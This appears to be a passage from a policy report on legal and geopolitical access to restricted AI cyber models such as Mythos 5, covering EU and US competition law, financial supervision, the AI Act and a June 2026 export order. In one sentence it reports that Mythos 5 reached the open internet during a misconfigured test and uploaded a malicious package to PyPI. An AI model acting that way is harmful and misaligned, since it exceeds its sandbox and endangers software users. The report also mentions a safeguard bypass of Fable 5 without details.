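A bank or hospital that wanted Mythos would struggle under the *Bronner* test. It would first have to prove that Anthropic is dominant, which is hard when OpenAI sells a strong rival and Kimi is free to download. ThreatCluster's *UK Banks Denied Access to Mythos AI Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports that OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine major British banks in May while they waited for Mythos. Such an offer would make it hard to call Mythos indispensable. The test also mainly protects firms that compete with the product's owner, and banks and hospitals do not compete with Anthropic.

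Another part of Article 102 fits banks better. It forbids a dominant company from treating equivalent customers differently in a way that puts some of them at a competitive disadvantage. HSBC could argue that it was as important and as secure as Morgan Stanley. It would still have to prove that the supplier was dominant, and a small bank with weaker security could not easily claim to be equivalent.

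A security company that sells code scanning has the most promising case, because it competes with Anthropic's own scanning service. A February 2025 ruling on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's dashboard screen, could help it. In 2018, the Italian energy group Enel asked Google to make Enel's app for finding and booking charging points work with Android Auto. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it about €102 million in 2021.

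The Court of Justice held that the indispensability condition does not apply when a dominant company built its platform for other companies' use as well as its own. It can be enough that access would make the app more attractive to customers and that refusing it could harm competition. Google could refuse if connecting the app was technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, it had to develop the necessary tools within a reasonable time, but could charge an appropriate fee.

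An excluded security company could argue that Anthropic also built its models for others to build on. Anthropic could answer that it never opened Mythos to developers in general and restricted it for security reasons from the start. The Court was considering dangers to the platform and its users, so a judge would have to decide whether danger to other people's computers also counts. It probably should, since otherwise competition law would penalise a developer for trying to prevent attacks. But a developer could not rely on that reason if it refused a well-secured rival while admitting less secure customers.

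Delay is a bigger obstacle than legal doctrine. Enel waited more than six years from its request to the Court's ruling, whereas Mythos 5's lead over open-weight models lasted five months. Competition authorities can order interim measures, but the European Commission has rarely done so.

American law is even less favourable. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, but the Supreme Court interpreted it narrowly in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004. Telecommunications law required Verizon, which owned the local telephone network in New York, to share it with competitors. A law firm that was a customer of one competitor, AT&T, sued Verizon for filling competitors' orders badly. The Court found no antitrust violation, because even a monopolist is generally free to choose its business partners.

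The main exception comes from the 1985 case *Aspen Skiing*. The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The jury could infer that the larger company was giving up profits to damage its rival. An organisation that Anthropic has never given access cannot point to a profitable arrangement that Anthropic ended. A security company that lost its access just after Anthropic launched a competing product would have a better claim, though Anthropic could still defend itself by showing a real security concern.

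In *Trinko*, the justices also worried that forced sharing discourages investment and turns judges into "central planners" who must set prices and terms. A general duty to supply security tools would therefore require a new statute and a regulator to run it.

### What financial supervisors can require of suppliers

Financial supervisors have more direct powers over technology companies that banks already use. In the EU, these powers come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Britain created a similar regime for "critical third parties".

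| | EU, under DORA | UK, critical third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates a supplier | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| Main ground | Financial firms rely on it, and a large failure would affect the system | A failure or disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence |
| Supervisors' powers | Demand information, inspect, make recommendations | Set resilience rules, demand information and tests, give directions |
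| Strongest sanction | National authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service | Regulators can restrict or ban the supplier's services to financial firms |

Both regimes aim to keep existing services running safely, and their strongest sanctions stop a supplier from serving banks. An order to stop serving a bank would put little pressure on a developer that already refuses to serve it. The British power to give directions is the broadest as written, but using it to make a company take on a new customer would stretch that power. A developer also becomes critical only when enough of the financial system depends on its services, so the fewer banks Anthropic admits to a restricted model, the weaker the case for designating it because of that model.

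The European authorities' first list, published in November 2025, included 19 companies but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. In July 2026 Rohit Dhawan, head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group and the British finance ministry's other AI champion, suggested designating AI companies alongside four American cloud providers that the government had just announced. According to Seers, he wanted to make the AI companies that banks already depend on more transparent and resilient. Designation could reveal how a developer allocates access, but it would not give a bank a right to the model. In the United States, the OCC can examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks, but that power, too, applies only when a company is already providing a service.

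Supervisors can do more through the banks' existing contracts. DORA requires financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. The ECB now wants those contracts to allow for rapid patching and banks to know how prepared each supplier is. A bank without Mythos could therefore ask a supplier that has it to scan the product the bank uses and to fix serious flaws within a set number of days. This would reduce the bank's exposure without adding another user of the model. A small bank may not be able to win such terms from a company the size of Microsoft, so supervisors or trade associations would have to press for them on behalf of many banks.

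Hospitals, water companies and town halls have no equivalent of the ECB to bargain for them, and DORA does not cover them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will help some of them when it applies in full in December 2027, because it requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities in the digital products they sell, whoever the customer is. Medical devices fall under separate rules, so the Act does not cover hospital scanners.

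## Is it unfair when some countries get access first?

British and eurozone banks waited for Mythos partly because of where they were. It is fair to put some countries first if the order depends on how safely each can use a restricted model and how much harm an attack there would cause. In 2026, ties to the United States and experience in testing AI seem to have mattered at least as much as these factors. Withholding the model from China is easy to defend, but the long wait for close American allies is harder to justify. Poor countries mostly need help that access to the model would not provide. A country that does not host the developer may be able to demand a look at a model, but it has no reliable way to make the developer give its hospitals and power companies access.

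### Who got in, and when

Britain got access early. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and published the results in April, when most other users were American. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, published by the London research institute Chatham House on 3 June 2026, described the world beyond the US, Britain and the EU as excluded. That was slightly overstated, because Anthropic had said the day before that it was adding organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, but it was true of most of the United Nations' 193 member states.

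The EU had to push harder for access. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded it after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems Europeans rely on. The Next Web reported that no European institution could see those findings. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, calling for ENISA, the bloc's cybersecurity agency, to get access to the model. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI was already discussing access to its own model with the Commission.

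Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA could become the first EU body to join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

The two sides then had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who wanted a framework for secure access on the European side first. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports another open question, which was how much Anthropic could see of EU systems when European bodies used the model. This worry was reasonable because Anthropic keeps the traffic on models of this class for 30 days, so an agency that searches its own network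 for weak points could leave a record of them with an American company.

On 12 June the US government used export law to prevent the talks from producing a result soon. It told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Some early partners, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) lists ENISA among those that lost access, though the agency had apparently not started using the model. On 26 June the government let some "trusted partners" have Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The restrictions ended four days later,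 but at first only approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

ENISA finally had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, when a Commission spokesman confirmed that it was testing the model (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence. Techzine adds that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1 and that, according to an insider, neither did AISI, even though Britain had early access in April.

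OpenAI was much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison favours OpenAI a little, because ENISA already had access to its GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), and the two had presumably settled most of the terms earlier. Still, this suggests that a European agency does not have to wait five months for every new model.

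Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing used the June shutdown to launch models they presented as alternatives to Mythos and Fable, according to Constantin (2026) in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*.

### The Chinese request

A representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The staff refused, and officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed when they heard about the request. This account comes from the New York Times, as reported in Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

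American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. That is plausible because the meeting was a "Track 2" dialogue, in which people without an official role discuss what their governments may later negotiate. A government can use such a meeting to ask for something without risking a formal refusal. But a researcher might also have asked on their own initiative, and the officials' claim was reported without evidence that outsiders can check.

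Whether the Chinese government knew of the think tank's request matters more for diplomacy than for access. Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so the government could have obtained the model through the think tank either way. Anthropic now considers this kind of risk whenever it reviews an applicant.

### The case for sharing across borders

Countries share most of their software, so a repair to Windows protects a hospital in Lyon as well as one in Ohio. This weakens other countries' case for early access to the model. Their case is stronger for software written and used mainly outside the United States, such as national tax programs or a local bank's payment system, because giving American suppliers early access does nothing to repair it.

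Flaws in such software can hurt people far away. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The code, NotPetya, spread through the networks of international firms with Ukrainian offices, including the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. An American government estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion. M.E.Doc's maker was a small family firm that probably would not have been on any list of globally critical suppliers. A model like Mythos might not have helped, since Ukrainian police said the firm had ignored repeated warnings about its security. But a rule that covers only a country's own companies would leave out foreign firms like this one.

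Chatham House also cites WannaCry, a self-spreading program that struck a few weeks before NotPetya. It disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it. Microsoft had published the patch about two months earlier, so WannaCry is better evidence for international help with installing patches than for access to a tool for finding flaws.

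Foreign users also depend on decisions they cannot influence. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adopted on 7 July, says that "non-European decisions" increasingly govern access, often without published criteria. It warns that Europe could remain a user of systems that others can suddenly switch off, as had just happened in June. Wider access would worsen this problem in one respect, because a power company that builds its defences around Mythos has more to lose from the next order than one that never had the model. A promise of notice before any cut-off might therefore be worth more to Europeans than earlier access.

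Poor countries can also argue that they had no part in creating these models, but criminals can use similar ones against them as soon as those models are free to download. If Americans and a few allies get months to prepare and everyone else gets none, the countries with the weakest defences will face AI-assisted attacks without ever having been able to use the technology to protect themselves.

### The case for holding back

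Many governments defend and spy through the same organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A government given Mythos to check its own ministries' software could also search the same programs for flaws to keep secret and exploit abroad. The developer would struggle to tell from its logs which the government was doing, because both searches look the same until someone reports or exploits the flaw. ENISA has no spying role, so it is a safer recipient than many national agencies.

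Rivals may also steal access they are denied. Concern that a group linked to China had used Mythos was one reason for the US order, according to a Semafor report relayed by TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026). If the group did get in, only approved organisations had the model at the time. This supports tightening security for existing users as much as approving fewer organisations.

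The same suspicion applies to the United States. Chatham House notes that American government agencies have Mythos too, and other countries have to trust them not to use it for attack. The WannaCry attackers relied on an exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own use until somebody stole and published it. Keeping the exploit inside one trusted country did not protect the English hospitals that WannaCry hit.

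American officials answer to American voters, and most people accept that a state has a duty to protect its own population first. That duty would justify giving Americans priority if access were scarce, as vaccine doses were in early 2021. But giving ENISA an account takes only some computing power and the staff time needed to vet the agency, and a hospital in Ohio can still have one. The duty therefore justifies withholding the model only where foreign access would endanger Americans, which depends on the risks of spying and theft. It also gives Washington a reason to help countries whose security failures could spread to American companies, as Ukraine's did to Merck.

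### Allies, rivals and poor countries

These arguments support a wait of weeks for *allies*. Giving AISI access first made sense because it had experience testing such models and its results helped everyone judge the danger, but this did not require making European defenders wait until September. By the time the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 55 days from becoming free to download, less than the 90 days usually allowed for repairing a flaw.

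Part of the delay was justified, because an agency needs a properly sealed environment before it runs a model like Mythos 5. The day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that the model had reached the open internet during a misconfigured test and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code for Python programmers. But with a published timetable, the EU would have known that access was coming and could have prepared such an environment in April.

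Refusing *rivals* the model is right, at least while it can do things that freely available models cannot. The refusal gained only about seven months, until the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. It also had a drawback, because a government that feels exposed may put more effort into building or stealing its own model. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that China promotes open AI in public but privately fears this closed American model.

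Chinese users should still get the repairs. A Linux patch works the same in Shanghai as in Chicago, and criminals can use unrepaired machines in one country to attack another. The US and China agreed in May to reopen official talks on AI safety, which had stopped in 2024. Those talks could produce a way for the two countries to warn each other about serious flaws without either handing over a model.

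Direct access for *low-income states* carries little danger but also brings little benefit. A finance ministry with two computer technicians is unlikely to mount a sophisticated spying campaign with Mythos. Like a small hospital, it would gain less from direct access than from a scanning service run by someone else and money to replace outdated machines. Anthropic could offer the service with little risk, but it has no obvious commercial reason to provide it free to a country that buys almost nothing from it, so donors would probably have to pay.

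### What the EU can demand under the AI Act

*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes the EU's AI Act as the most comprehensive law of its kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including those that pose a "systemic risk" to public safety or security across the EU. The Commission can require access to a model to evaluate it.

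The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to show whether the developer is obeying the Act. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission's request must then state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

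The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows officials to ask for the model's source code, its parameters and the computers that run it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can order the developer to switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests. They may appoint outside experts, after considering whether the experts have had contracts with a developer in the previous year.

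A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it from the market.

All this is still very different from a right to use the model:

| | Evaluation under the AI Act | A right of use |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | The Commission and experts it appoints | Hospitals, utilities, software makers and other defenders |
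| Purpose | To check compliance or investigate a systemic risk | To find and repair flaws in their own systems |
| Limits | Access must suit the aims of the evaluation | Depend on the terms of supply |
| Does EU law provide it? | Yes | No |

An official who evaluates Mythos may learn that it can break into power stations, but Article 92 doesn't let the official give the stations the model so that they can protect themselves. The sanctions wouldn't help the stations much either, because withdrawing a model from the European market would leave European defenders with less access.

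ENISA got Mythos 5 through negotiation, for defensive use, and not through the AI Act's evaluation power, which belongs to the Commission. The Next Web mixes up the two kinds of access when it treats ENISA's testing as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work. The Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary, which may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but nobody involved has confirmed that it did.

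The AI Office also needs skilled staff to use the power, and it began enforcement with a team of 36. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Campaigners urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations and, if needed, fines followed.

### If the developer stays away, or US law forbids supply

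A developer might try to avoid the Act by keeping its model out of Europe. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the Act's duties on the maker of a general-purpose model apply once the company has placed the model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. That left the Commission's power over Mythos Preview in doubt in April. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has argued for a broader reading, under which the Act could also apply when people in the EU use the output of a system that runs abroad. On that reading, a Mythos report about a flaw in a German company's software might be enough for the Act to apply.

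The doubt matters less for Mythos 5, because Anthropic sells a public version of it, Fable 5. Once Anthropic sells Fable 5 in the EU, it can hardly claim that the model is not on the market there, and officials who can ask for employee-level access could probably ask to see it with the safeguards off. The doubt would arise again the next time a developer shares a model only with a few American partners.

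American law is a harder obstacle. If the US government bans foreign access and the Commission requires it, the developer cannot obey both. It would most likely obey the government that controls its headquarters, staff and computers, then pay the European fine or leave the European market. The Commission could argue that American law is no excuse under EU law, and it might win in a European court years later, but no European hospital would have received the model in the meantime.

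A new law could go further and make access for European defenders a condition of selling AI in Europe. Whether they got access would still depend on American permission and on how much the developer wants to sell there. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, including $7.5 billion from the EU and $50 million from a small country outside it. The developer would take the EU's demand seriously but might not even negotiate with the small country. Only a few large markets could make such a demand with any hope of success.

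The European Commission has chosen guidance instead. By the end of 2026 it plans to publish a "Blueprint" with criteria for which European organisations should get restricted models and security conditions for using them. The Blueprint should also cover how the EU will respond if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. Under the Commission's plan, it will create no new obligations for developers, and The Record notes that the plan as a whole has no legal force. The Commission also promises a secure platform where European organisations can test models on simulated networks, but they will have to bring their own accounts and pay their own costs, so the platform would not help a hospital that Anthropic has refused.

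### What can the other countries do?

Chatham House thinks that "middle powers", meaning countries with some influence but no leading AI industry, can either align themselves with a superpower or work together. A country that aligns itself might offer an American company data or cheap energy in return for access. But such a deal does not guarantee the newest models in a crisis, as the June order showed when it treated citizens of allied countries like all other foreigners.

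Chatham House prefers cooperation between governments. Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and others already belong to a network that shares information about AI risks. They could add rapid-response teams and emergency contacts, and negotiate with developers as a group. Developers want these customers to trust them, and also want to avoid a breakdown of the systems everyone uses.

ENISA's experience suggests that negotiating as a large bloc does not by itself bring faster access. The EU negotiates for 27 countries, yet it waited months longer than Britain, which had a respected team of testers to offer. A competing supplier may also have helped, since OpenAI was offering its model while Anthropic hesitated. A group is probably better at winning good terms, such as confidentiality for what its members find. The Commission is considering joint procurement, which could spare small member states from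 negotiating alone.

*Domestic models* could not be switched off from abroad. The French bank BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with Mistral, a Paris AI company, to prepare for powerful hacking models, according to heise. But catching up would be slow, and the Commission estimates that Europe would need hundreds of billions of euros, much of it from private investors, to build its own leading general-purpose models. The Commission's current research and digital programmes devote about €200 million to AI for cybersecurity. A domestic model that is a year behind could still find many flaws, but it would not give its users a head start over attackers with newer models.

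Open-weight models are available now, and nobody can switch off a copy that a country runs on its own machines. In November, a UN scientific panel recommended them, alongside smaller systems built for a single task, as one way for countries to benefit from AI without the newest closed models. It added that results with any model depend on skills, data, computing power and institutions (summarised in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). This is good advice for routine defence, but it doesn't give defenders a head start, because attackers can download an open-weight model on the same day. The strongest open-weight models also need hardware that many poor countries would have to rent abroad, which would leave them partly dependent on foreign suppliers.

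*International agreements* have so far had little effect on access. By June, the G7 group of rich democracies was debating who may use the most powerful models and whether governments can cut off access (Li 2026, *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access*). In November, the EU renewed its push for global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and a group of campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to support it. Uuk describes both efforts but mentions no commitment to give anyone access.

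A treaty giving every country equal access would need the consent of the United States, which has little reason to agree. A narrower agreement among allies seems more achievable. For example, the United States could promise to give allied hospitals and power companies 30 days' notice before cutting off their access, except in an emergency, and to tell an ally about any serious flaw that American users find in its critical software. Neither promise would require the United States to share a model with a government it does not trust.

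## What happened when the United States used export law to control access?

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's two newest models off the market worldwide by sending the company one letter, and it lifted the restriction 18 days later. This was the first known use of American export law against a particular AI model. The law worked quickly, but it cut off American defenders along with the foreigners it targeted. Customers had no warning, and no court decided whether the order was lawful.

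### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

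Under US export law, foreign persons include organisations incorporated abroad and people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents of the United States. The requirement therefore covered a British engineer in London, the same engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and applied immediately. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the requirement did not cover. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

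Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company restored access to the models. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

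Commerce dropped the export requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company had promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. The June executive order had made this kind of cooperation voluntary, but it is hard for a company to refuse while its best products are off the market.

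The government also continued to influence access after the licence requirement ended. From 30 June Anthropic needed no licence to give Mythos 5 to anyone, but it was still coordinating with the government about partners outside the approved American group. ENISA waited until September for access.

Speed is the best argument for this kind of control. If the bypass had really opened Mythos-level abilities to the public, criminals could have started using them that weekend, whereas an ordinary regulation takes months. But officials took much longer to restore access than to remove it. A partner on the 26 June list lost two of the 21 weeks between the releases of Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the free model that matched Mythos 5 in tests.

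### Who lost access and who kept it

The order affected users of the safer model most. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of users. Constantin reported that Lutnick's letter did not name the older Mythos Preview, which some early partners kept. The security firm Dragos could therefore keep hunting for zero-days, while programmers in the United States lost access to Fable 5 even for tasks like building a web page.

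Companies also had to find out where they were using the models unknowingly. A sales platform or coding tool may pass requests to Anthropic automatically, and some tools switch to the newest model as soon as it appears. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a foreign contractor's use of a controlled model through such a tool could also count as an export. The law firm advised clients to map these connections even if all their own staff were American.

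The exemption of 26 June was narrower than the original order. It covered the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained blocked, so Mythos came back first despite having fewer safeguards. This makes sense if who uses a model matters more than its safeguards, since an approved power company is less likely to attack anyone than an anonymous subscriber. But it left small American firms outside the list without either model, although the order had never forbidden Americans to use them.

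A developer that already checks identities could apply such an order more precisely. Anthropic could probably use its present verification programme to keep many American users connected while suspending others. Dividing the users of a public model by nationality would be much harder.

Two days after the order, 54 security chiefs, practitioners and vendors published an open letter asking the government to lift it. They also asked for "an open, scientific and transparent process" for future risk assessments (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). They argued that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese Kimi models could also find insecure code, so the order took a good tool from defenders without denying attackers much. Some signatories sell security products and may want the best models for their own business, but anyone can test their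 claim about the other models.

### The government's reasons

Outside the letter, officials gave several reasons for the order. On 12 June one of them told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had alarmed the administration, which had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026).

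Another reported reason was the suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cautions that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote when the restriction ended that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

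Each reason calls for a different remedy. Anthropic could repair a faulty safeguard, but it could not secure the government's computers. If Chinese spies had gained access, Anthropic needed to tighten security for existing partners, and shutting out programmers in Canada would have done little good. Lutnick gave no specific reason in his letter, so Anthropic had to find out in meetings which problem to solve.

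Hoefer, a government relations strategist, distinguishes two tests that a government could apply before it controls a model. The first is whether the model adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere, and the second is only whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic relied on the first test when it reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. This would make no difference under the second test, which is easier to apply because officials need to examine only one model. Hoefer takes seriously the main justification for the second test, that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. But nearly every leading model has some ability that officials could call dangerous.

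The first test suits the June case better, because withdrawing Fable 5 could prevent only attacks that the models still on sale could not support. Anthropic's results suggest that the bypass did not enable any such attack. The company also says that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though outsiders could not check this because CAISI had paused its public reports. Still, the government let Fable 5 return after one narrow fix, which suggests that it no longer considered the danger grave.

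### OpenAI's launch without an order

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, which goes further than OpenAI's own statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to a report in The Information summarised in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. The approval criteria were unclear.

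Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also said that a staggered launch was not its preferred method. The limits ended on 8 July. By then CAISI had tested the model, and OpenAI had sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day.

This delay did less damage than the order to Anthropic, because nobody lost a model they had already built into their work. But it was not very precise either. OpenAI held back all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the cheaper Terra. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, so delaying Terra could hardly have kept a new ability from attackers.

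OpenAI's experience also weakens the suspicion that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic. The suspicion had some basis, since the Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products earlier in the year and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the ban was right. Rozenshtein (2026) also reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But less than two weeks later, the government was limiting the release of one from OpenAI. The two cases still differed, because the government made a request to OpenAI before launch but threatened Anthropic with prosecution after launch.

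### Is remote use of a model an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad. A company normally checks a published list to see whether its product needs a licence for a given country. BIS can bypass the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

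Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

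The letter covered people inside the United States through the concept of a *deemed export*. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a chip designer in Texas shows restricted blueprints to a colleague from India on a temporary visa, the designer has exported the blueprints to India.

Applying these rules to Fable 5 took two further steps, both of which Mayer Brown calls novel. Commerce had to treat the model itself as a controlled item. The nearest precedent was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered model parameters, but the Trump administration had said it would not enforce that rule. Commerce also had to treat using the model remotely as receiving it. But BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a company was not exporting a program when it let foreign customers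 run it on the company's server, as long as they could not download the program or obtain its code. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers, but they cannot access the model's parameters, which stay on the servers.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, nevertheless considered the order's legal basis "facially plausible". He separated three things that the government might be controlling:

| What counts as the export | Who would be affected | How well export law fits |
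|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Mainly foreign staff at Anthropic | Well, because the parameters are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who receive them | Arguably, because the answers may count as controlled information |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because BIS has not treated remote use as an export |

Controlling the parameters could also keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The government's best argument for applying export law to ordinary users is based on the model's dangerous answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An exploit that Fable 5 wrote for someone in Moscow might therefore be an export. But this argument would not cover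 a French student who asks for help with an essay. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could justify banning all foreign use only as a precaution, and would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter required a licence for the models and did not mention individual answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. The essay also considers a claim Commerce might make, that access amounts to handing over the technology if a foreign laboratory can train a rival on a model's answers, a technique called distillation. It responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one. This analogy is less persuasive if distillation works well, and Anthropic has itself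 complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models this way.

The worldwide scope is also hard to justify. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using that provision against every foreigner in every country. Commerce could reply that a Chinese agency might hide behind a company in Toronto, but that reasoning would extend a rule about a few named countries to the whole world.

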